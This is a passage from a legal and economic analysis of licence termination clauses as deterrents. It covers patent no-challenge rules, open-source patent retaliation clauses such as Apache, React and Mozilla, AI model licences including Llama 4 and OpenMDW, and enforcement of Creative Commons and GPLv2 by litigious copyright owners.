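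The 2014 version of this exemption did not cover promises not to challenge the licensor's rights. It covered clauses allowing termination on challenge only in exclusive licences, under which the licensor could not license anyone else or use the technology itself. The 2004 version had covered these termination clauses in all licences. The Commission explained in its 2014 guidelines that a threat to terminate can have the same effect as a promise not to challenge, especially if the licensee has bought machinery that works only with the licensed technology. An exclusive licensor needs more protection because it may depend on one licensee for all its income from the patent.

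The Commission replaced these rules on 1 May 2026 with *Commission Regulation (EU) 2026/877* (2026), which again excludes non-challenge clauses. The law firm Steptoe's *Licensing Innovation Inside the EU's New TTBER Regime* lists these clauses among the terms whose treatment has not changed, so the exception for exclusive licences has probably survived too. Companies have until 30 April 2027 to bring existing agreements into line, according to Osborne Clarke's *EU updates Technology Transfer Block Exemption Regulation for fast-changing digital economy* (2026).

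A clause outside the exemption can still be legal, but the parties have to be able to justify it on its own. The rest of the licence keeps its protection. Still, the Commission has given the practical effect of termination more weight than the Delaware court did. Llama's clause would raise a somewhat different question under either approach, because it applies when licensees assert their own rights rather than when they attack Meta's.

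### Laws against groundless threats

Some legislatures have restricted threats that never lead to a lawsuit. Under the UK's Intellectual Property (Unjustified Threats) Act 2017, which updated a protection dating from 1883, a person harmed by a threat of infringement proceedings can sue whoever made it for damages and an injunction against further threats. The claim fails if the defendant proves that there was an infringement.

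The Act mainly protects retailers and other customers. A shop that receives a letter about one product among thousands will often find it cheaper to stop selling the product than to hire a lawyer, so a patent owner could cut off a rival's sales without having to defend the patent. The Act does not apply to threats over making or importing a product, so it would not help a manufacturer in MedImmune's position. It does not cover copyright either. Parliament has kept such a law for more than a century, which suggests that legislators believe people respond to bare threats, but does not show how many shops give in.

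### Why the threat is strong

In the deterrence formula, p is close to 1 for a patent challenge, as it is for any suit against the licensor. A licensee can try to stay hidden, though, by helping someone else's case, as Rates Technology accused Speakeasy of doing, or by having a lawyer ask the US patent office to re-examine the patent without naming the client. The owner has a strong reason to respond, since a finding of invalidity could end royalties from every licensee. Courts presume a patent is valid until the challenger proves otherwise, which raises w.

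The loss L is large because a patent applies to everyone, including people who never signed a contract. A company whose licence has ended can't keep making the product, because anyone who makes it without a licence infringes the patent, even if they came up with the invention independently. MedImmune earned most of its revenue from one product and had no quick way to replace it.

An open-weight licence that relies on copyright gives the licensor much less leverage. Copyright doesn't stop anyone from independently creating something similar, and many users can switch models. Some open-source licences include a patent licence that ends when the user sues, but how much the user then loses depends on whether the licensor has any patents the user needs.

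### Weak patents and the owners' reply

The main objection to these threats is that they protect patents that should be invalidated. If the licensees with the most reason to challenge a patent are afraid to, they keep paying royalties and pass some of the cost on to their customers. Competitors without a licence may stay out of the market. The danger is greatest when every serious competitor has a licence, because then none of them can challenge the patent without risking that licence.

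Patent owners reply that a licensee should not be able to challenge a patent while keeping the benefits of the licence. City of Hope (2006), the research hospital that owned the disputed patent jointly with Genentech, told the Supreme Court that MedImmune wanted to stay immune from suit and hold the owners to their side of the deal while it decided whether to repudiate its own. The Federal Circuit had made a similar point in *Gen-Probe*. If the challenge succeeds, the owner loses its patent, but if it fails, the licensee only has to keep paying the agreed royalty. An owner who expects this may charge more at the start or refuse to grant licences. Posner added that a no-contest clause can lead to earlier challenges, because it makes a company examine the owner's rights before it signs. The doll maker in the case before him had used its doubts about the copyrights to negotiate a lower royalty.

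That reply is fairly convincing where the licensee could study the patent first. It is less convincing for MedImmune, which signed in 1997, more than four years before the patent existed, and could not have known exactly what the patent office would grant. The objection has also weakened somewhat since *Lear*. Nearly anyone can now ask a board of the US patent office to cancel a patent, usually for much less than the cost of a lawsuit, so the public depends less on licensees to challenge bad patents. But a licensee whose contract treats such a request as a challenge would still risk its licence by making one.

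## Open-source licences that end when the user sues: React to OpenMDW

Patent owners use termination clauses to protect their patents from licensees, while open-source programmers use similar clauses to protect a shared program from its users' patents. Hundreds of people may contribute to one program, and any of them, or any company that uses it, may have a patent on something the program does. Permission to copy the code is little use if one of those patent owners can sue everybody who runs it.

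### Apache 2.0

The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that hosts hundreds of open-source projects, published version 2.0 of its licence in 2004. Section 2 gives users permission under copyright to copy, change and distribute the program. Under Section 3, each contributor grants every user a free licence to any of the contributor's patents that the contributed code necessarily infringes, alone or in combination with the rest of the program. The contributor can't revoke that patent licence, with one exception.

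The exception applies when a user starts patent litigation alleging that the program, or any contribution in it, infringes a patent. The defendant can be anyone, whether a contributor or a company that only runs the program. A counterclaim also counts. Copyright suits and patent suits about other products do not trigger the clause.

The user loses the patent licences for that one program on the day they file the suit. The copyright licence in section 2 continues, so the user's loss depends on which patents the contributors own. Suppose a company sues a cloud provider for running an Apache-licensed database that uses the company's patented way of compressing data. If a chip maker contributed code to the database and has a patent on how that code sorts records, the company now needs the chip maker's permission to keep using the database. If no contributor has a relevant patent, the company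 can keep using the database despite its lawsuit.

The Mozilla Public License 2.0 (2012) has a harsher clause. A user who brings a patent suit over the software loses the copyright licence as well, and so can no longer lawfully copy or distribute the code. Luis Villa, who worked on the licence, explained the choice on a mailing list of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that approves open-source licences, writing that losing a patent licence is often a "toothless" remedy. A major software company that often sued over patents had told the drafters that it would never ship software under the new licence, which they "counted as a win". Michael Dolan (2026), who runs legal programmes at the non-profit Linux Foundation, agreed in the same thread, *For Approval*, that ending patent rights alone is a weak threat.

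Villa's anecdote concerns one unnamed company, but it shows a response that the deterrence formula leaves out. The company kept its patents and avoided the software instead of promising to stop suing.

### React

Facebook released React, a code library for building web pages, in 2013 under the Apache licence. In 2014 it switched to a BSD licence, a short permissive licence that does not mention patents, and added its own patent grant. The grant ended automatically if a user, or one of the user's subsidiaries or affiliates, brought a patent claim against Facebook over anything, or against anyone else over React or a Facebook product. A company with a patent on phone cameras could lose its patent rights in React by suing Facebook over a camera. Some counterclaims in suits that Facebook had started were exempt. The copyright licence continued in every case, as it does under Apache 2.0.

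Some corporate licences from around 2000, including two from IBM, had similarly broad patent clauses that also applied to patent claims unrelated to the licensed software. Richard Fontana (2026), a lawyer at the software company Red Hat who took part in the same OSI thread, recalled that critics of those licences had persuaded later drafters to be more restrained.

In July 2017 the Apache Software Foundation barred its projects from including code under Facebook's licence, and gave projects already using such code until the end of August to remove it. The foundation wants anyone to be able to reuse its software, and it objected that the patent terms passed a risk on to those users, to Facebook's advantage. Facebook removed the terms from the licence for a database engine that some Apache projects relied on, but on 18 August it announced that it would keep them for React. It said the company's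 success had made it a target for meritless patent suits.

On 14 September Matt Mullenweg, co-founder of the publishing software WordPress, announced that its developers would rewrite their new editor without React, even though this would delay the release. WordPress updates went to more than a quarter of all websites, and Mullenweg was not comfortable with all of them inheriting the clause. Eight days later Facebook said it would move React to the MIT licence, which has no clause ending the licence if the user sues. React 16 came out under that licence on 26 September, and WordPress stayed with React.

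It is hard to tell whether the clause ever stopped a patent suit. Companies seldom announce a decision not to sue, and Facebook's own patents gave them another reason not to, since it could have countersued. The clause also could not do much to deter firms that buy patents only to sue over them, because they make no products and have little use for a web library.

By contrast, organisations avoided React publicly, and those that did were lawful users with no apparent plan to sue Facebook. They worried about passing the licence terms on to others. Their reaction also seems large compared with what they stood to lose legally, because a user who triggered the clause would have infringed a patent only if Facebook owned one that covered React. The MIT licence does not mention patents, so when Facebook moved React to it, users lost an express patent licence and would have had to argue that permission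 to use the software implies one. Many developers evidently still preferred the MIT licence to a written patent grant with a condition their lawyers had to explain.

### Clauses in model licences

Meta's Llama 4 licence ends if the licensee sues anyone over the model or its outputs. The clause follows Apache's wording in several places and, like Apache's, covers counterclaims. But the claim can concern "intellectual property or other rights owned or licensable by you", which includes copyright, trade marks and perhaps the right to control one's own likeness, and the licensee loses every right under the agreement. A novelist who uses Llama 4 would lose her licence if she sued a chatbot company, claiming that its Llama-based product had reproduced pages of her novel. The clause is narrower than Facebook's old patent grant in one respect, because a suit over an unrelated Meta product does not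 trigger it.

The Linux Foundation introduced OpenMDW (Open Model, Data and Weights) in May 2025 as a permissive licence for everything in a model release. The first version ended a user's rights only if the user sued over patents. White (2025) writes in *The Open Source Legacy and AI’s Licensing Challenge* that this clause was meant "to deter patent assertions" by users. Version 1.1, released on 28 May 2026 after comments from corporate legal teams, made one substantive change, extending the clause to copyright suits. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* describes Nvidia's decision to adopt OpenMDW as the strongest sign of support so far.

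The clause in OpenMDW 1.1 applies to licensees who "file, maintain, or voluntarily participate in a lawsuit" against "any person or entity". "Maintain" seems to cover an author who was already suing when she downloaded the model. "Voluntarily participate" would cover joining an existing case as a plaintiff, though presumably not testifying under a court order. It is debatable whether staying in a class action counts as voluntary participation. In a typical American class action over copyright, a few authors sue on behalf of thousands of others, who belong to the class unless they opt out.

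A licensee loses all rights under OpenMDW if they file a lawsuit claiming that the "Model Materials" (the weights and any related code, data and documents supplied under the licence) "directly or indirectly infringe any patent or copyright". They keep their rights if the suit responds to "a corresponding lawsuit first brought against" them.

According to Dolan, a complaint about a particular output triggers the clause only if it also asserts that the model itself infringes. Dolan compares a model to the image editor GIMP, which someone could use to copy a protected picture without GIMP itself infringing anything. A plaintiff might also try to avoid triggering the clause by complaining only about the copying done during training. Whether such a complaint asserts that the finished model "indirectly" infringes is open to argument.

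| Licence | Suits that trigger termination | Rights that end | Does a counterclaim count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Patent suits over the software | Patent rights | Yes |
| Facebook's React grant | Patent suits over React or Facebook products, or against Facebook over anything | Patent rights | Yes, with an exception |
| Mozilla 2.0 | Patent suits over the software | Patent and copyright | No |
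| Llama 4 | Suits over the model or its outputs, based on any intellectual property or other rights | All | Yes |
| OpenMDW 1.0 | Patent suits over the model materials | All | Not in reply to a corresponding suit |
| OpenMDW 1.1 | Patent or copyright suits over the model materials | All | Not in reply to a corresponding suit |

### The dispute over OpenMDW 1.1

Dolan submitted version 1.1 to the OSI for approval on 13 August 2026. Fontana objected within an hour. Many open-source programmers believe that AI companies trained models on their code unlawfully, and Fontana asked whether a programmer who sued over this should lose the right to use the model and any code released with it.

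Dolan's reply rests on what he calls symmetry, the principle that a licensee should not benefit from a licence while telling a court that the licensed material is unlawful. For software in 2004, such a claim would realistically have been about patents. Model publishers have more reason to fear copyright claims, because developers build models from huge collections of other people's writing, pictures and code. David Rudin (2026), another lawyer in the thread, added that a licence covering several kinds of right is a single bargain, and that a licensee who attacks one part should not keep the rest.

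The lawyer Pamela Chestek answered that a programmer can infringe a patent without knowing that it exists, but copyright infringement requires copying, which the publisher chose to do. She asked about a publisher that includes someone's MIT-licensed code in a release and ignores the MIT terms. Dolan confirmed that the code's owner would trigger the clause by suing over it. He rejected an exception for suits brought in good faith, because every plaintiff claims to be acting in good faith. To Chestek, this meant that an innocent party had to give up a claim against what might be a deliberate wrong.

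As Dolan pointed out, an owner who sues loses only their own licence and keeps their claim. They can still win damages and ask the court to stop distribution of the model. They can also send demands and negotiate first, because only a lawsuit triggers the clause. Dolan compared the plaintiff he had in mind to SCO, a company that claimed in the 2000s that Linux infringed its rights while it continued to distribute Linux. He argued that a programmer who believes a model consists of stolen work would hardly want to keep building on it, and has many other models to choose from.

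Still, a threat can discourage a lawsuit without forbidding it, as the patent cases showed. The effect depends on how much the plaintiff needs the model. Suppose a picture agency has a 25% chance of winning $8 million in a copyright suit that would cost it $1 million. Suing is then worth $1 million on average. If the agency's search service is built on the model and replacing the model would cost $3 million, the clause makes suing a loss of $2 million on average. If the agency only uses the model for occasional tasks and can switch for $20,000, suing is still worth $980,000. These figures are invented, but most individual programmers and authors are probably closer to the second case.

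This makes two of Dolan's arguments hard to reconcile. If a wronged programmer loses nothing they want under the clause, it gives publishers little protection from such programmers. But Dolan also wrote that legal exposure was the only reason a publisher that respected copyright had decided against going ahead, and that for small publishers the realistic alternative to version 1.1 is to publish nothing openly. The arguments fit together best if the clause is aimed at large copyright owners that also use AI. Dolan pointed to more than a hundred American lawsuits over training, whose leading plaintiffs include news organisations, film studios and music labels. Such companies might well have products that depend on a model. But a copyright owner that never uses the model loses nothing by suing, so the clause can't remove most of a publisher's risk.

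A plaintiff who loses the licence may also lose less than the wording suggests. Dolan told TechTarget that a file of weights is "basically data" and contains no copyrightable works. If that is right, the plaintiff may be able to keep running the weights without infringing copyright. The termination would then matter mainly for the accompanying code and documents, and for any patents or database rights the publisher has.

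### Evidence inside the weights

A programmer who suspects that a program contains stolen code can often read its source and compare it with the original. Moming Duan argued in the thread that a model offers nothing comparable to read, so a copyright owner may have to accept the licence and use the model before discovering that it contains their work. Stefano Maffulli (2026), a former head of the OSI, saw no difficulty, because the owner can test the model, find the infringement, sue, and then stop using the model, much as someone who sues Mozilla over a patent loses the licence to Firefox. He agreed, however, that the clause makes lawsuits harder for people who believe that a model's weights contain their work in compressed form.

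Kevin Fleming (2026) raised a narrower problem. Proving that a model reproduces a work requires running it and collecting the outputs, and a plaintiff loses permission to run it by suing. Somebody outside the case would have to produce any further evidence. A well-advised plaintiff would do most of the testing before filing, and a court could order the publisher to allow more. The problem would be worse for someone who files quickly or can't afford an expert, and worse still if the clause applies to a plaintiff who is already suing when they first download the model.

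### How much the plaintiff should lose

Participants also disagreed about which rights a user would lose by suing. A release may include several models, sample code, data and papers, sometimes on different websites. Fontana argued that ending the rights in one item because of a claim about another might break the OSI's rule that a licence must not restrict other software distributed with the licensed work. Dolan replied that the clause applies only to the materials supplied under one agreement, not to everything a publisher has released under OpenMDW. He offered to publish guidance encouraging publishers to list what each release contains. That would help a company work out what it could lose, but it wouldn't change the licence.

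Simon Phipps (2026) objected on more basic grounds that a licence cannot assure software freedom if it withdraws the freedom to run a program for any purpose when the user sues over copyright. Open-source advocates regard that freedom as the first one a licence must provide. Dolan found an old OSI-approved licence, from the library organisation OCLC, that ends if the user sues a contributor for any kind of intellectual property infringement. Fontana answered that past approvals do not bind the OSI, which can reject a licence for failing to provide software freedom even if it breaks no specific rule.

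On 29 August Chestek suggested that the OSI consider version 1.0, which ends only over patent suits, and put off the question of copyright until the law on training was more settled. Two days later Carlo Piana proposed limiting termination to whatever the lawsuit was about, so that a suit over one program would not end the licence to unrelated models and documents. Fontana thought that version 1.0 with such a change "might be unobjectionable". The OSI, which had encouraged the Linux Foundation to submit the licence, had not made a decision by then. In mid-September its executive director, Duane O'Brien, told members in *Linux’s 35th Anniversary and the Open Frontier* (2026) that working out whether software licences suit AI models would be "messy".

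It is too early to know whether lawful users will avoid OpenMDW as they avoided React's patent terms. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (2026), a post on the licence's own website, counted 48 groups of releases from 12 groups of publishers under the licence's two versions. The count covers publishers who chose the licence, whereas the React dispute began with users who had to accept one. Fontana told TechTarget that he saw no compelling reason to choose OpenMDW over Apache 2.0 and knew of no plans to use it for Red Hat work.

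### A lawsuit shows itself, and misuse does not

Releasing the weights only slightly weakens the threat to end a user's licence if they sue, because a lawsuit is public. The publisher would still need to find out whether the plaintiff kept using the model after suing. If the publisher is the defendant, it can probably ask in discovery, as long as it persuades the judge that the answer is relevant. Another defendant could ask too, and might tell the publisher what it learned. Someone who misuses a downloaded model at home doesn't have to answer such questions unless somebody identifies them and takes them to court.

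None of this discourages misuse. OpenMDW has no use restrictions, so a criminal who writes malware with an OpenMDW model hasn't broken the licence. Llama 4 has use restrictions, but its litigation clause could penalise a victim of misuse. If an actor who uses Llama sued over a fake advertisement that someone else had made with it, claiming that the output infringed their right to control the use of their likeness, the actor's licence might end on the day of filing. The person who made the advertisement would keep theirs until Meta discovered the breach and chose to act.

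## Automatic termination where breaches are easy to find: photographs and Linux

Some licence breaches are easy for outsiders to find. Visitors to a website can see that it has published a photograph without the photographer's name. Anyone who buys a television receiver that runs Linux, the free operating system, can check whether the maker offers the source code (the human-readable form of the program), as the licence requires. In both fields, the older licences ended automatically after even a small mistake, and some copyright owners made money by looking for mistakes.

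### How a small mistake ends a licence

Creative Commons, a non-profit, writes standard licences for photographs, articles and music whose authors want others to reuse them. Its CC BY licence lets anyone copy and publish a work if they credit the author. Before version 4.0, the licence would "terminate automatically upon any breach", according to the version 3.0 text quoted in Creative Commons' *4.0/Termination*. The user could then get the licence back only with the owner's express permission, even after correcting the credit. The user also could not start again with a fresh copy, because an early text reprinted in O'Reilly's *Creative Commons Licenses* defined the licensee as someone who had not previously violated the terms.

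The GNU General Public License version 2 (GPLv2) covers the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Anyone may copy, change and sell a GPLv2 program, but a company that distributes it must include a copy of the licence and either the source code or a written offer to supply it. A company that distributes the program on any other terms automatically loses its rights. People who got copies from that company keep their rights as long as they comply. GPLv2 has no procedure for restoring lost rights, but a Munich court ruled in 2004 that a violator can regain them at any time by starting to comply.

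Both licences attach their conditions to copying and distribution, so a breach can lead directly to an infringement claim, as in Jacobsen's case. Some lawyers doubt that copyright covers model weights, but no one seriously doubts that it covers photographs and kernel code.

### From a faulty credit to a demand letter

*Rise of the Copyleft Trolls* (Stewart, 2022) describes how photographers demand money from people who credit their pictures incorrectly. A photographer uploads a picture to Flickr or Wikimedia Commons under an old Creative Commons licence, and a blogger uses it with the credit "Photo: Wikimedia Commons". The licence requires the author's name, the picture's title and usually a web address and a link to the licence, so this incomplete credit ends the blogger's rights at once. The photographer, or a company such as Pixsy, runs software that searches the web for copies of the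 picture, and someone then checks the credit. The blogger receives a letter demanding perhaps $750, $1,500 or $3,500. If the blogger doesn't pay, the photographer can sue for copyright infringement.

American copyright owners who registered their work in time can claim statutory damages without proving a loss. The court sets the amount, between $750 and $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

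Suppose a photographer demands $1,500 from a small website. The website has a 50% chance of proving fair use, the American exception that permits some copying without permission, but getting a ruling would cost $25,000. If it loses, it will also owe $3,500. Fighting would therefore cost it $26,750 on average. Even a website certain to win would save $23,500 by paying the demand, unless the court made the photographer cover its fees. Stewart reviewed 44 court opinions in cases involving Creative Commons licences, 34 of them in cases brought by one photographer, Larry Philpot. No court awarded fees to the defendant in any of Philpot's cases.

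The photographer would also lose money by suing, an average of $8,250 if his own costs were $10,000. But if nine recipients out of ten pay and he sues the tenth, the ten letters still bring in a net $5,250, and the lawsuit helps persuade later recipients to pay. These invented figures show why a licensor might carry out a threat to sue even when the lawsuit costs more than it recovers.

### What photographers have won

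Philpot, a concert photographer from Indiana, filed 154 federal lawsuits between 2014 and March 2021. Marco Verch, a German who posts stock pictures, filed 41 in 2019 and 2020. Philpot testified that he had earned very little from photography outside litigation. He could recall one shoot for a hidden-camera show and 88 cents for a picture of Prince taken at a concert he had paid $2,000 to attend. Stewart reports how five of Philpot's cases ended.

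| Defendant | Photographs | Result for Philpot |
|---|---|---|
| Music Times (2017) | Two | $5,000, but no attorneys' fees |
| Media Research Center (2018) | Two | Nothing, because the court found fair use |
| LM Communications (2018) | One | $3,500, but no attorneys' fees |
| Scene Entertainment (2019) | One | $10,500 plus $12,910 in attorneys' fees, after the defendant failed to appear |
| Wide Open Country (2019) | Two | A $40,000 settlement |

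The largest payment came from a defendant that had tried to correct its mistake. Wide Open Country, a country music site, had credited one picture only to "Wikimedia Commons". After a letter from Philpot's lawyer, it changed the credit to his username, according to a case summary by Creative Commons, but that was not the credit he had specified. He sued for $150,000 per photograph. The site said the two pictures had brought in $6 and $120, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Photographer Sues for Failure to Provide Creative Commons-Required Attribution* (2019).

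Judges grew impatient with Philpot. One in Texas called him and his lawyer copyright trolls (people who make a business of suing over copyright) and refused their request for fees. Courts have been much harder on deliberate infringers. In 2021 another photographer won $139,000 from the news site LifeZette, which had used his picture of Senator Elizabeth Warren thirteen times without credit, removed information identifying him, claimed the copyright and refused to take the picture down.

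The fair use defence has become harder to win since then, at least in some states. *Independent Journal Review*, a news site, used Philpot's photograph of the rock musician Ted Nugent in a humorous list of signs that one's father is a conservative. A trial court ruled this fair use, but in February 2024 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed. It reasoned that Philpot and the site had both used the picture to show what Nugent looked like, and that the site had not credited Philpot, as he usually required. The decision binds the federal courts in Virginia, where the Media Research Center had won on fair use in 2018.

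The article about conservative fathers had earned $2 or $3. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Fourth Circuit Issues a Bummer Fair Use Ruling* (2024) argues that Philpot lost less than that, because the site would have looked for another free picture rather than pay the $3,500 he says he charges. The defendant told the blog that it had offered Philpot $30,000 to end the case. If so, a missing credit gave him the leverage to get an offer, which he turned down, of about ten thousand times what the article had earned.

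The $150,000 in a demand letter is still far above what a court would normally award for an honest mistake. Plagiarism Today's *Kurt Cobain Photo Sparks Copyright Battle* (2026) covers a dispute over a photograph of Cobain that had no Creative Commons licence. A financial company had told a contractor to use only free images on its blog, and the contractor wrongly believed that this one was free. The company removed it promptly after a takedown notice. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Use of Kurt Cobain Photo in Blog Post Is Copyright Infringement*, the court held that the infringement was not wilful, which limits statutory damages to $30,000. A blogger who receives a demand letter is unlikely to know about that limit.

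Leaving out a credit saves a website almost nothing, so b in the deterrence formula is close to zero and even a modest threat ought to deter it. Websites keep getting credits wrong because they don't realise they are breaking the licence. They learn of the threat only when the letter arrives, and its main effect then is to make them pay, although many would have corrected the credit if the photographer had asked.

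### McHardy's claims over Linux

German law has no equivalent of statutory damages, and an owner who gives work away may get no damages at all. In 2017 the appeal court in Hamm agreed that a university had infringed copyright by breaching GPLv2, but refused to award damages. Wolters Kluwer's *Germany* explains that a user who complied would have paid no fee, and that the owner did not sell the program under any other licence. An owner can still ask for an injunction, and a manufacturer may then have to stop selling its product.

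The programmer Patrick McHardy once led the core team of Netfilter, the part of the Linux kernel that controls network traffic. For several years he wrote to companies that sold devices containing Linux and accused them of breaching GPLv2. He could look for breaches by buying a device and checking what came with it. In July 2017 he bought a satellite television receiver made by Geniatech, a Chinese company, and found neither the source code nor a written offer to supply it.

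His letters asked for a signed promise not to breach GPLv2 again, with a penalty if the company broke it. Such promises are routine in Germany. Once someone has infringed, German courts presume that they may do it again, and generally accept only a promise backed by a penalty as proof that they won't. The penalty for breaking a signed promise goes to the person who demanded the promise, whereas the fine for breaching an injunction goes to the state.

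Marcus von Welser, who was Geniatech's lawyer and is therefore a partisan source, describes in *Opposing the Monetization of Linux* (2018) how the demands typically grew. The first letter pointed out one obvious breach, and the company fixed it and signed a promise to comply, thinking that would end the matter. A second letter identified another breach and asked for a new promise with a higher minimum penalty. McHardy then listed further breaches and often demanded a five-figure sum in euros for each. Some were obscure, such as failing to state that the offer of source code would remain valid for three years. By then McHardy no longer had to prove that he had written any of the code, because he was relying on a contract.

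The IPKat (2019), a blog on intellectual property, adds that McHardy returned to the same companies several times, raising one violation each time. The promises could include a confidentiality clause, which made it hard for the companies to act together. This secrecy also makes it uncertain how many cases he brought and how much he collected. Geniatech told a court that McHardy had acted in more than 38 cases, demanded €1.8 million in at least one, and collected more than €2 million in all. The court did not check those figures. Practical Technology, a journalist's site, later put the number of companies at more than 50.

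### Geniatech refuses to sign

Geniatech brought its products into line with GPLv2 but would not sign. In July 2017 McHardy wrote to the company that he was terminating its licence to his code, then asked a court in Cologne for an injunction, which the court granted without hearing Geniatech. The injunction forbade the company to distribute any version of Linux in breach of GPLv2, or to link to one. After hearing both sides in October, the court upheld part of the injunction but found that McHardy had no right to terminate the licence by letter. Armijn Hemel, a compliance specialist who had checked Geniatech's work, wrote in a discussion on the Linux news site LWN (*TLDR; GPL is the new BSD*, 2018) that the company was complying by then.

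Geniatech appealed. Harald Welte, a former Netfilter colleague of McHardy's, attended the hearing in March 2018 and described it in *Report from the Geniatech vs. McHardy GPL violation court hearing* (2018). More than 15,000 people had worked on Linux, and the judges doubted that McHardy was a joint author of the whole. They thought that he could at most object to the use of the parts he had written, and that he had not shown clearly enough which parts those were or that copyright protected them. He had submitted a disc of change records and said that he had written about 50,000 lines, but more than a hundred released versions of the kernel contained none of his code.

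The judges paused the hearing so that McHardy's lawyer could telephone him. When it resumed, McHardy withdrew his request. He had to pay both sides' costs, but his withdrawal meant that the court issued no judgment for other companies to rely on. Von Welser reports that the judges had indicated that enforcement might be an abuse of the law if its aim was to profit from compliance errors, but they never ruled on the point.

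Netfilter's developers had suspended McHardy from the core team in 2016, after losing contact with him over his enforcement. Three current and former members of the team sued him in 2020. The parties settled at the end of 2021, and the project published the District Court of Mannheim's *Court Order* (2022) the following month. McHardy and the three plaintiffs all promised not to enforce their copyrights in the Linux kernel or Netfilter's programs without the consent of a majority of the active core team. Consent counts as refused if a majority has not agreed within two weeks. The restriction also applies to penalties under promises that companies had already signed, and a company facing a claim can use the lack of consent as a defence.

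The plaintiffs paid the costs of the case, and the settlement did not apply to proceedings already under way in Hamburg. But the settlement took away McHardy's power to act alone, which neither the text of GPLv2 nor years of complaints from other developers had done.

### Time to correct a mistake

Creative Commons changed its termination rule in version 4.0, published in 2013. The licence still ends automatically on a breach, but it returns automatically if the user corrects the breach within 30 days of discovering it. During the drafting, one participant complained that under the old rule a blogger who made a minor mistake could not use the work again "even to correct his mistake". Others pointed out that users could not ask for permission from anonymous authors, such as many contributors to Wikipedia. One argument for the old rule was that a news photograph may be valuable for only a few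 days, so a publisher with 30 days to add a credit could add it after most readers had gone.

Version 4.0 partly meets that objection, because the photographer can still sue over the days when the credit was wrong, even after the user corrects it, as Plagiarism Today's *Creative Commons Launches Version 4.0 of Its Licenses* points out. The correction only lets the user keep using the work. Photographs under older licences are unaffected, and their owners can keep using the old terms for new pictures.

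Version 3 of the GPL, published in 2007, had already introduced something similar. A violator who stops the violation gets the licence back provisionally, and permanently if the copyright owner sends no notice within 60 days. If the owner does send a notice, and it is the owner's first to that violator, the violator can still get the licence back permanently by correcting the problem within 30 days of receiving it. The Linux kernel stayed under version 2, so these periods did not apply to it.

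In October 2017 a group of kernel developers promised to apply the version 3 periods to their own contributions. Red Hat, Facebook, Google and IBM made a similar promise the next month for their code under GPLv2, except when defending themselves against legal action. Other companies later joined what became the GPL Cooperation Commitment. These promises bind only those who make them, so any other copyright owner can still use the old terms, and a kernel with thousands of contributors has many potential plaintiffs. In Germany, an owner could probably also demand a promise not to infringe again, backed by a penalty, even after the violator had corrected the mistake, because restoring the licence does not by itself remove the presumption that the violator will reoffend.

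Creative Commons has also tried to change how copyright owners behave. In 2021, after what it called an "alarming increase" in enforcement, it published its *Statement of Enforcement Principles*. The statement says that enforcement should aim mainly at getting people to comply, that legal action should be rare, and that enforcement may involve money but should not be a business model. It also asks owners who use the older licences to reinstate anyone who corrects a mistake. Creative Commons' *New License Enforcement Principles for Public Comment* (2021) conceded that the principles had limited legal "bite", because Creative Commons does not own the copyright in other people's photographs. Flickr hosts many of those photographs and has more power over the people who post them. Doctorow's *Flickr to copyleft trolls* (2023) reported that Flickr had turned against this kind of enforcement.

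### Compliance or income

Welte brought the first German court case to enforce GPLv2, and he still defends enforcement by individual programmers. He argues that if only one organisation could sue, it might be too friendly to industry. He also notes that manufacturers were still breaking the licence almost 15 years after the first court cases. But he thinks the only aim of enforcement should be compliance. In his view, anyone who needs large penalties to make a big company comply should collect them openly and give the money to free software groups.

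Verch told Computer Weekly that most people use his pictures correctly and that he pursues only a small number who don't. A credit can also be worth money. Stewart cites the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, who argues that a photographer may give some pictures away to advertise paid work, and loses that advertising if publishers leave out the name. Philpot made the same argument in court but could point to only one person who had contacted him after seeing a credit. Creative Commons accepts that damages may be the only way to make a repeat offender comply.

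In *Netfilter project*, a comment on LWN's report of the settlement, xophos (2022) argues that suing rich companies is a deterrent because the press coverage encourages others to comply before anyone sues them. That is plausible for a public lawsuit, but it fits McHardy's method badly, because a company can't learn from a penalty that another company has agreed to keep secret. If his first letters listed only some of the breaches he knew about, as Geniatech's side suspected, he was also leaving mistakes in place so that he could charge for them later.

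Critics add that the letters frighten people who have done nothing wrong. Cory Doctorow, a writer who has long supported Creative Commons, says in *An Open Letter to Pixsy CEO Kain Jones, Who Keeps Sending Me*, on his site Pluralistic, that Pixsy demanded $600 from him over a photograph he had credited correctly, then apologised and withdrew the demand after he objected. A less experienced blogger might have paid. Creative Commons' *Copyleft Trolls* (2022) condemned enforcement as a business model and warned that it was reducing trust in open licences generally. Stewart advises readers never to use a photograph under a Creative Commons licence older than 4.0. Anyone who follows that advice will also avoid pictures by photographers who would never have sued, much as WordPress planned to avoid React.

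AI developers could write equally strict termination clauses but would find them harder to use this way, because finding a particular model inside someone else's product usually takes more work than searching the web for a photograph or buying a receiver to test. The photographers also needed to know whom to sue. In 2020 Philpot tried to make two internet companies, GoDaddy and Domains by Proxy, identify customers who he believed had used his pictures without proper credit. One of the customers objected, and a federal court in Arizona blocked the request.

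## Meta's Llama licence and its legal footing

If Meta identifies and locates a company that is using Llama to write malware, it can end the company's licence and sue. To win, Meta would have to show either that copyright protects the weights or that the company made a binding promise. If it relied on the promise, it would also have to show that federal copyright law doesn't preempt the contract claim. Even if Meta won, it might recover little. In the deterrence formula, these problems reduce w, the chance that a court upholds the claim, and L, the loss that Meta can impose.

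### What the licence forbids

According to Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), websites, social media platforms and providers of public computers had acceptable use policies long before generative AI, and have enforced them unevenly. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* bans using the model for warfare, weapons, espionage, the nuclear industry or writing malware. It also bans removing the model's safety measures or helping others remove them.

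Some of these bans cover lawful work, such as a defence ministry's own research. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta invites researchers, government agencies and others to write in if they want to do something the policy prohibits, and promises to consider each request individually.

Meta may terminate the Llama 4 licence if a user breaches any of its terms, including the acceptable use policy. The breach doesn't have to be serious, and Meta doesn't have to warn the user. The user also has no right to time to correct the breach, unlike under a Creative Commons 4.0 licence. A user whose licence ends must delete the model but doesn't have to prove they have done so. The terms that protect Meta from liability still apply after termination, as does the clause requiring disputes to be heard in California's courts under California law.

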